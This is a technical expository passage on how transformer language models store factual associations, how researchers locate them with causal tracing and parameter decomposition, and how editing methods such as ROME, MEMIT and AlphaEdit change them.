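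For whole transformers, researchers usually give capacity in bits per parameter. Picking one object out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs the equivalent of five parameters to store such a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on invented biographies 1,000 times each, and about 1 bit for 100 times each. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of the GPT family trained on random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

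The newest estimate, from October 2026, is at the lower end. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a set of random triples. The required width grew logarithmically with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, 19 dimensions were enough, with 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table.

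Counting the embeddings makes this storage much less efficient, because each of the 16,640 entities had its own learned vector, and at this size the embedding table held 99% of all parameters. The facts amount to about 700,000 bits, at 14 bits each, and the whole network had about 321,000 parameters, or 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all their sets of 1,560 facts or more. Facts that followed a rule took less room. When relations were symmetric, or when one relation combined two others, a narrower network was enough for all but the smallest sets.

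These figures don't mean that each fact has five weights of its own. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the smallest change for a single association alters every weight leading out of an active unit, which can be nearly 17 million weights.

### Can an edit avoid interference altogether?

In a doctoral thesis, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that under superposition no edit can be both perfectly general and perfectly local. The argument rests on these assumptions:

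- One matrix of d × d weights stores n pairs exactly, so that it returns the right value for every key.
- There are more keys than dimensions. The ratio α = n/d is about 2.1 in the thesis's figures for Llama-2 7B.
- The keys are nearly orthogonal, with overlaps of at most c/√d, where c is about 1.1 for the same model.
- An edit is general if the edited key returns its new value, and local if the values of all other keys stay the same.

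The proof starts from the smallest change, which disturbs the values of the other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. The editor may add a correction that does not affect the edited key's value, which leaves d − 1 free numbers in each row of the matrix. Perfect locality requires this correction to cancel the disturbance at the other n − 1 keys. When n is greater than d, there are more conditions than free numbers, so some interference remains. Guo concludes that the values of the other keys move on average by at least (c/√d)(1 − 1/α) times the intended change.

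In the small example of the four sights, the tower's key equals the Louvre's plus the Colosseum's minus the Capitoline Museums', since (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0, 0). Any matrix that still returns the old values for those three must return Paris + Rome − Rome, which is Paris, for the tower, so the tower's city can't be changed without changing the value of at least one other sight.

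So the core of the argument holds for a linear memory, and the rate it gives is about right. For random keys, the correction with the least squared interference typically moves other outputs by √(1 − 1/α)/√d times the intended change. With 4,096 dimensions and α = 2.1, this correction lowers the movement from about 1.6% to 1.1% of the intended change.

But a movement of 1.1% need not make an answer wrong. It counts as an error only under the assumption of exact storage, which is hard to satisfy. With more keys than dimensions, a matrix can store values exactly only if the same sums hold among the values as among the keys, as they do for Paris and Rome above. For arbitrary facts, a more workable standard is that the right value scores highest. By that standard, the theorem of Barnfield and colleagues allows a clean edit, because replacing one random value with another produces a new random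 list of the same length, and below the threshold some matrix almost certainly recalls all of it. However, that matrix may differ from the old one in every weight.

The assumptions also make the editor's task easier by limiting the overlap between any two keys to about 1/√d. This excludes closely related subjects such as chimpanzees and gorillas, so the bound covers only interference between unrelated facts. The "general" requirement is also weak because it doesn't cover new wordings. A reworded question about chimpanzees produces a slightly different key. If that key overlaps with the original by 2/3, as the gorilla key does, the smallest change shifts the outputs for both by the same amount. This conflict between changing the answers to paraphrases and preserving related facts arises even when there are fewer keys than dimensions.

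Guo also derives a budget, the number of edits after which the total interference exceeds a tolerance τ:

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α)),

where η is the average size of an edit. For Llama-2 7B this gives about 13. The step is weaker than the impossibility result, because it adds up the interference as if every edit pushed in the same direction. The proof itself treats edits as independent, in which case their effects partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of their number. On the same figures, the typical total would then reach the tolerance after about 85 edits.

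In the thesis's own test, Llama-2 7B edited with ROME retained 91% of other facts after ten edits and 84% after fifteen, which fits the lower number. However, Guo chose τ to match the point where retention measurably declines, and values of τ between 0.05 and 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19. The comparison of four models of different widths is better evidence, because the observed limit rose from about 5 edits to 13, close to the predictions. This supports growth with √d more than it supports any particular budget.

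### Nonlinear units and sparse activity

A transformer's MLP layer has nonlinear units, which can separate keys that a single matrix can't. In the example of the four sights, we could add a unit that sums the first two activities and turns on only if the total exceeds 1.5. The total is 2 for the tower, 1 each for the Louvre and the Colosseum, and 0 for the Capitoline Museums. Only the tower turns the unit on, so changing the unit's outgoing weights can change the tower's stored location to Rome without affecting the other three.

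*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an MLP layer is still an associative memory, but the overlaps that matter are between patterns of hidden units, after a rescaling. In the paper's simplest construction, the hidden overlap is approximately the square of the input overlap. Squaring reduces a chance overlap of 1/64 to 1/4,096, but it reduces the apes' overlap of 2/3 only to 4/9, so nonlinear units of this kind protect unrelated facts much better than related ones. The approximation has an error of about 1/√m with m hidden units, so unrelated keys in a layer with 16,384 hidden units would still overlap by about 1/128.

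Methods such as ROME change only the second matrix of an MLP layer. For that matrix, the hidden patterns are the keys, and the output is still a weighted sum of the hidden units' activities. Guo's counting argument therefore applies again, with the number of hidden units in place of d. With a wider hidden layer, the conflict arises at a larger number of associations.

Sparse activity concentrates the interference on fewer facts. Suppose each key activates 16 of the 16,384 hidden units at random, all equally strongly. About 63 in 64 of the other keys then share no unit with the edited key, so their outputs do not change. The rest typically share one unit, and their outputs move by 1/16 of the intended change. The root-mean-square movement across all the other keys is still 1/128 of the intended change, the same as for dense random patterns, which spread the interference over every fact. Which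 is better depends on how far each output can move before its answer changes. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), which traces the failure of repeated editing to superposition, recommends trying larger models with sparser architectures.

The counting argument does not apply to changing the whole MLP layer, because the layer's output is then no longer a weighted sum of fixed activities. Garcia and colleagues tried this in a one-layer transformer that had learned which author wrote which book. They trained a new MLP layer on the complete revised list of facts and swapped it in for the old one. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines the new answers, their paraphrases and the unedited facts. The best existing editing method they tried, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. The swap barely worsened the model's predictions of words that did not express facts. The experimenters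 could train the new layer on every fact it was meant to keep because they had written the whole list themselves.

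## What it means to say that a fact has a location

Each weight in a network helps to store many facts, yet researchers regularly report where in a model a particular fact is. They can mean any of three things:

- A *readable location* is a small group of units whose activities reveal the answer, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in.
- A *causal location* is a small group of units whose activities affect the answer, so that the model answers differently if an experimenter changes them during a run.
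- An *editable location* is a small region of weights that an editor can change to produce a new answer without changing unrelated ones.

A place in a network can have one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a unit is active whenever a sentence names a landmark in Paris, but every weight leading out of it is zero. The unit and its incoming weights are a readable location, because the unit's activity reveals the city. They have neither of the other two properties, because forcing the unit on or off does not change the network's answer, and neither does changing the incoming weights.

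Another network answers "Paris" if an even number of a certain 100 units are active and "Rome" if an odd number are. Each unit is active for a random half of all sights. Flipping any single unit changes the answer, so each unit is a causal location, but someone who knew the activities of 99 units could still only guess the city. Editing one fact through a single unit's weights would also change other facts, because a weight change applies to every input, while a change to an activity lasts for one run. For example, disconnecting a unit that is active for the Eiffel Tower would change the tower's city to Rome, but it would also change the city of every other sight that activates the unit.

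In a last example, an early MLP layer supplies the city, and a later MLP layer outputs zero for every sight. The later layer's output therefore contains no information about the city, and removing the layer has no effect. But its hidden units still respond differently to different sights, so an editor can change its second matrix to make the output strongly favour Rome when the hidden units show the tower's pattern. The answer changes, although the later layer had no part in producing the old answer and the early layer still supplies Paris.

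### MLP layers as key-value memories

The search for facts has concentrated on MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each hidden unit of an MLP layer acts as one small memory. Its key is the list of weights leading into the unit, and its value is the list of weights leading out. For an incoming vector x, the layer's output is

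Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of unit i, and f is the layer's nonlinear function. The closer x is to a key, the more of that unit's value the layer adds to its output.

Geva and colleagues' keys are fixed weights, while Meng and colleagues use "key" as in the earlier arithmetic, for the activity pattern over all the hidden units. Both describe the same computation, but they suggest different places to look for a fact. It might belong to a particular hidden unit in Geva and colleagues' description, whereas in Meng and colleagues' it belongs to a pattern, and the matrix stores it along with everything else.

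Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 hidden units in each MLP layer. They sampled ten units per layer and found the 25 pieces of text that most strongly activated each unit. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, a unit's texts often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

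The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the text that most activated the unit. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. One unit in layer 15 favoured the word "each", which came next in 68% of the 50 texts that most activated the unit.

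A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, or hundreds of memories at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. So the study found units that respond to recognizable patterns such as "television shows", but these patterns are not facts, and the predictions mostly came from many units together. The students also saw only the texts that activated a unit most strongly, which are weak evidence of what the unit contributes when it is less active.

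### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) narrowed the search to individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences. The method scores each hidden unit by how strongly the probability of the correct word depends on the unit's activity as that activity rises from zero to its usual value. The highest-scoring units are the fact's "knowledge neurons".

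Suppressing these units weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it, which is evidence for a causal location. Two preliminary case studies also used the units to update or erase facts. The paper's stated limitations are that it tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and did not establish how the units interact or whether a model can use the stored knowledge in reasoning.

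The main criticism came from *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), which reports tests on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. The scoring method used to find knowledge neurons also picked out neurons for grammatical patterns, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron has anything to do with facts. Changing the selected neurons tended to shift the probabilities without changing which word was most likely. A few neurons can therefore measurably affect an answer without being enough to determine it.

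### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for causal locations in GPT models with a method they call causal tracing. It runs one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal variation among embeddings, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
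3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces the vector at one position and layer with its clean copy and lets the model continue from there.

The experimenter then compares the probability of the right answer, "Seattle", in the last two runs:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | restored) − P(Seattle | corrupted).

Repeating the restored run for every position and layer gives a map of the vectors that can bring the answer back.

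Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. This effect in the middle layers was a new finding. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from them.

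To see which part of a layer was responsible, the experimenters restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. A single MLP layer adds so little that this version of the test restores several neighbouring layers together, so a peak in the map marks a band of layers rather than one layer.

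A restored vector can bring back "Seattle" because it already contains the city, or because it only identifies the Space Needle and later layers supply the city. Meng and colleagues separated these cases by restoring a vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLP layers in between add the city, or information from which the rest of the model can compute it.

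From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. To test whether MLP layers store facts, they used ROME to change the weights of a single layer. The edits worked, which they took as support for their account.

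### The best layer to edit

If causal tracing shows where a fact is, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and then tried to overwrite it with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success as

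(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

Edits to this model usually change layers between 4 and 9, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The edits still worked, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

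Taken alone, these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because when nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including two forms of fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it for tracing to explain. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. The conclusion did not change when they measured success on reworded prompts, or on similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

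Tracing helped most with a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble it, in which an edit makes the model give the right answer even when noise is added to the subject. The relationship was statistically clear, but tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. Always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

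Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same running sum, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. The earlier example with the silent MLP layer works this way. This explanation also fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it undermines the use they make of successful edits as evidence of where a fact is stored. If an edit works at a layer where tracing finds little of the fact, a successful edit can't show that the fact was there.

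Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is useless, since it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their results cover only short English prompts about simple relations, in models of up to six billion parameters.

### Rewordings and other kinds of model

The location that tracing finds can also move when the wording changes. Benz and colleagues traced several prompts for the same facts in GPT-2 XL:

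| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

These are a few hand-picked cases, and all the layers lie in the same broad region of the model. Tracing is also too coarse for a difference of two or three layers to mean much. Still, using a method that edits a single layer requires choosing that layer, and here the layer identified by tracing depends on how the experimenter phrases the fact.

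For the Space Needle prompts, Benz and colleagues also converted the running sum at each layer into a ranking of next words. "Seattle" was already in the top ten at layer 2 or 3, long before the traced layer, likely because of the word "downtown" in the prompt. When they rephrased the prompt to end with "the iconic Space Needle of", "Seattle" no longer appeared early. So although the answer was readable in the early layers, it probably came from an association between "downtown" and "Seattle" rather than from recalling anything about the Space Needle.

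In another case, Benz and colleagues edited the model to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Tracing pointed to layer 7, but they edited layer 17, the default in their software. Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa appeared among the top ten words at layer 39. Afterward, "Germany" was the top word as early as layer 24. Editing layer 7 gave similar results. At least in this case, the new answer emerged by a different route, so the edit did more than put a new country where the old one had been.

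Researchers have also used tracing on masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, whereas GPT models write one token after another. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of the same size. They added blanks to the end of each prompt and measured how much restoring a vector helped recover the right answer in the first blank.

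The strongest effects in the middle of the computation were again in early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. In a GPT model, attention can't draw on later tokens, so the whole name first becomes available at its last token. In a diffusion model, attention draws on the entire text, so the whole name is available at every position. Dream may have inherited the pattern from Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model whose weights its developers started from. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so its result is better evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on left-to-right training.

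However, recall in the diffusion models had weaker and more spread-out peaks, even for facts that both kinds of model answered with similar confidence. Qwen2.5 and Dream also had a secondary effect in early attention layers. Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at a time at various token positions and layers. Editing worked best at the subject's last token, but the best layers only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

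### Pieces of weight matrices

All of these experiments look for facts in units, positions or layers, and one possible explanation for their mixed results is that these are the wrong parts to examine. Under superposition, a feature is a direction across many units, so a fact that looks scattered over units could be compact in some other description. Many researchers look for such a description with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite an activity pattern as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. These features may be only modestly easier to interpret than ordinary hidden units, judging by the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

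Sparse autoencoders describe activities, but an editor has to change weights. Parameter decomposition therefore divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector with v_c and outputs u_c multiplied by the result, so it responds to one direction in its input and adds one direction to its output. The smallest change that stores a new association, worked out earlier, is also a rank-one matrix.

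A piece of a network may matter for many facts, even if only a few pieces matter for each fact. For example, the earlier matrix that returned the cities of the four sights can be written as two pieces. One outputs Paris when the first unit is active, as it is for sights in Paris, and the other outputs Rome when the fourth unit is active, as it is for sights in Rome. Only the Paris piece matters for the tower, since removing the Rome piece would leave the tower's answer unchanged. But the Louvre's answer also depends on the Paris piece, so changing that piece's output to Rome would change the answer for both sights.

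There are infinitely many ways to write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which as few pieces as possible matter for any given input and each piece is as simple as possible. They train a second network to estimate each piece's importance, from 0 to 1, at every position in a text. Removing all or part of a piece whose importance is 0 should not change the model's output, while a piece whose importance is 1 has to stay.

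Bushnaq and colleagues require that any combination of unimportant pieces can be removed without changing the model's output. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two pieces might have large effects that cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one does. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they try some at random and use an optimiser to search for those that change the output most. This search also guards against a decomposition that merely memorises the model's outputs. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text but has nothing to do with how the model works. These pieces would pass if the test always removed all the others, but they would interfere with one another whenever it left some of them in place.

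Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. The 24 weight matrices yielded about 10,000 pieces that were in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) mattered at any one position in the text. Many were active on recognisable kinds of text, such as the first characters of emoticons or text inside brackets.

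The description is only approximate. With only the pieces that the second network marked as having any importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training computation. The adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that mattered a great deal. The divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much robustness to demand, because an adversary can also exploit tiny effects that would hardly ever matter in practice.

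The number of pieces a behaviour seems to need depends heavily on this choice. In one case study, the model had to close an angle bracket after two symbols. Fourteen pieces were enough to predict the bracket under the gentler test, but they failed completely when an adversary chose what to remove. For a shorter version of the prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial removal to select the pieces and ended up with 162.

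In the same case study, one causal location probably has little to do with brackets in particular. Removing one piece in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction, while removing all the other output pieces selected in that layer only lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think the crucial piece mainly sets the usual size of the activities that later parts of the model receive.

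### Whether edits to pieces stay contained

If a piece does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six pieces in one MLP matrix that were active mainly on the opening characters of emoticons, such as a colon, and hardly at all on the same characters elsewhere. When they replaced the output direction of one of these pieces with the direction for the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

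Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. They trained the additions to produce the "o" and leave other predictions alone. With only ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit on both measures. They call their example cherry-picked, since they chose a behaviour for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. They see more promise for hand editing where good training examples are scarce.

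*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) came closer to editing a stored association. Its variant of the method searches only for the pieces of each matrix that matter on chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder, so it needs much less computation. The chosen inputs were two lines of Python code that load software libraries, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd".

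Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. Removing the pieces that mattered for only one of the two lines erased that line's completion and barely changed the model's predictions on other text. They then took two pairs of pieces and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model now completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". It still predicted "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts, and most other predictions hardly changed.

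This edit was well contained, but it required knowing what to protect. When Vigouroux and Sharkey searched for pieces using only the two lines, with no ordinary text for comparison, removing the pieces they found caused heavy side effects. The two lines also shared many pieces. In a smaller model, the researchers found 77 pieces for the two lines together, and 32 of these also turned up when they decomposed the model for each line separately.

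Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested containment in larger models, but on a single weight matrix in each. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of its features as a target, and removed the pieces that seemed to affect that feature most. They then divided the change in the target feature by the change in the other features, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random pieces. A ratio of 1 means that choosing the pieces was no better than picking them at random:

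| Method for finding the pieces | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cao and colleagues | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Cao and colleagues' method ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations as it learns the pieces, and trains them to reproduce the matrix's own output. The older method uses the model's final output, which gives a less direct signal in a deep model. The comparison may favour the newer method because it measures success by features of activations, although Cao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for the test. Even the best result in their table, for Qwen-3-8B, was far from a clean edit, since the change in the target feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the others.

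None of these three groups used the pieces to teach a model a new fact about the world and then tested it on rewordings and related facts. The association between "numpy" and "np" is a short memorised sequence, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit. A model can express such knowledge in many ways, so an editor would first have to choose texts that cover them. The model may also store the same fact in several redundant ways, and the method could find one and miss the others. There is also less evidence from large models. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, but only one matrix of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model.

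## How methods for editing a single fact work

No one has a list of every fact an edit should leave alone, so most current methods rely on a sample. The editor runs ordinary text through the model, records the keys that reach a particular weight matrix, and solves for a weight update that adds the new fact while changing the outputs for those keys as little as possible. The methods differ mainly in how strictly they preserve those outputs.

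### One edit with ROME

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which they used to change the Eiffel Tower's location in a language model from Paris to Rome. Newer methods handle far more edits, but many of them still follow ROME's steps.

The editor starts by choosing a layer. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used layer 18, the centre of the band of MLP layers where causal tracing showed the largest effects. They changed only that layer's second matrix, W, which maps keys (patterns of hidden units) to values that the layer adds to the running sum.

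Next, the editor needs a key for the tower. The hidden activity at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower" depends partly on the words before the name, so a key from one sentence might not work in another. To address this, the editor has the model generate 20 short random texts, puts the name after each, and averages the 20 resulting activity patterns into one key, k. Without these texts, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100. Using longer texts, or more of them, made almost no difference.

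This key represents the tower but not what the sentence then says about it. In a GPT model, the words "is in the city of" can't influence the vectors at the tower's name, because they come later. A sentence that goes on to give the tower's height produces the same key and so receives the same new value after the edit.

The value therefore has to bring in Rome without losing what later layers need to know about the tower. To find it, the editor keeps all weights fixed, replaces the layer's output at the tower's last token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent for at most 20 steps to reduce

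−log P(Rome) + D.

P(Rome) is the probability of "Rome" after the edit prompt, and D measures how far the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" are from the original ones. The editor averages the log term over the random texts, as with the key. The final z is the new value, v*.

Meng and colleagues include D to limit what they call essence drift, in which the model starts treating the subject as a different kind of thing. After constrained fine-tuning taught GPT-2 XL that Liberty Island is in Scotland, the model began to describe the island as a university campus. ROME does not always prevent this drift. After a ROME edit credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

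All that remains is to make W return v* for k. Many changes Δ would do this, and ROME uses the one with the smallest total squared effect on ordinary keys. If C is the sum of xxᵀ over ordinary keys x, that total is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. Minimising it while requiring Δk = v* − Wk makes every row of ΔC a multiple of kᵀ, which gives

Δ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

If C were the identity matrix, this would be the smallest change worked out earlier. Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys of 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, including tokens that aren't part of names. They compute C in advance, and an edit to GPT-2 XL then takes about two seconds.

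### What the matrix C protects

For any other key k′, the output moves by

Δk′ = (v* − Wk)(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The side effect still depends on an overlap between keys, but C⁻¹ shrinks the contribution of directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Suppose keys have only two components, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that ordinary keys vary mostly in the first component. The editor changes the value for k = (1, 1):

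| Other key | Movement under the smallest change | Movement under ROME's change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the common direction | 50% | 1% |
| (0, 1), in the rare direction | 50% | 99% |

ROME's change reduces the total squared disturbance across all ordinary keys about 25-fold, but the key in the rare direction now receives almost the whole change. C therefore shifts interference from common keys to uncommon ones. If the directions that distinguish landmarks from other words are rare in ordinary text, the Louvre's key could be among those C protects least.

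### Three scores

To test for this kind of damage, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into models. Most later work reports the three scores that they used with it:

- *Success*, or efficacy, is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one in the sentence used for the edit.
- *Paraphrase*, or generalisation, makes the same comparison in reworded sentences, two for each edit.
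- *Specificity* uses ten sentences about similar subjects for which the old answer is still true, such as the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. It is the share in which the old answer is still the more probable of the two.

With single edits to GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% on success and 99.1% on paraphrase. Specificity fell from 83.0% in the unedited model to 78.9%, so ROME changed some neighbouring facts, though far fewer than ordinary fine-tuning did.

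### Many edits at once

ROME requires an exact match for one new fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It drops the exact requirement and looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new associations together. With the keys of the new facts as the columns of K₁, and the differences between their desired and current values as the columns of R, the change is

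Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ is the average of xxᵀ over ordinary keys x, multiplied by a weight (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old associations count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME memorises the new associations exactly, while MEMIT does so approximately.

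For a single fact, MEMIT's formula gives ROME's change multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If q is 4, for example, the output moves 80% of the way to its target. Weighting the old associations more heavily lowers q, which protects them better but moves the output less far toward its target.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change much. It first finds the vector that the running sum should contain after layer 8 at the subject's last token. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the gap between the current sum and that vector, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each step because changing one layer alters the keys of the layers above it. Rerunning the model also lets later layers make up part of any shortfall from earlier ones.

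After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on success, 88.6% on paraphrase and 73.7% on specificity. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, scored about 50% on all three, which is chance level because each test compares two answers. For small numbers of edits, however, ROME scored higher than MEMIT on paraphrase and slightly lower on specificity. Meng and colleagues attribute the higher paraphrase score to ROME's requirement that each new fact be stored exactly.

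### Directions that preserved keys barely use

MEMIT balances preserving old associations against storing new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is meant to avoid this tradeoff by restricting the change to directions that cannot affect the preserved keys. It stacks keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions in which the preserved keys have large components, while those with an eigenvalue of zero are at right angles to all the preserved keys. AlphaEdit keeps only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 and uses them to build a matrix P that removes a vector's components along the other eigenvectors.

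Multiplying any change Δ by P gives a change that responds only to the remaining directions. If the preserved keys had no component at all in those directions, then ΔPK₀ = 0 and their outputs would stay exactly the same. For one edit, leaving aside AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the solution is

Δ = (v* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk).

In AlphaEdit, P replaces ROME's C⁻¹. C⁻¹ reduces the weight of each direction according to how much ordinary keys use it, whereas P excludes some directions and treats the rest equally. In a series of edits, AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so AlphaEdit computes it only once. Adding P to MEMIT takes one line of code.

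AlphaEdit uses orthogonality to protect stored facts, a remedy that Hinton and colleagues described in the 1980s. Their associative network needed the stored patterns themselves to be orthogonal, whereas AlphaEdit works with whatever keys the model has and stores the new fact using only the part of its key that is orthogonal to the preserved keys.

In the earlier ape example, projection gives the same weights in one step that repeated lessons would eventually produce. If an editor raises the chimpanzee's output from 0 to 1 and includes the other three apes among the preserved keys, their outputs stay at 0. But the output for a bonobo, whose key was not included, still rises to 2/9.

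Language models have many such bonobos, because the preserved keys are only a sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, consider it infeasible to obtain keys for everything a model knows, and they also use a sample. (Their method edits attention weights as well as MLP weights, since tracing in the model Qwen2.5-7B showed strong effects of attention in roughly the first five layers.)

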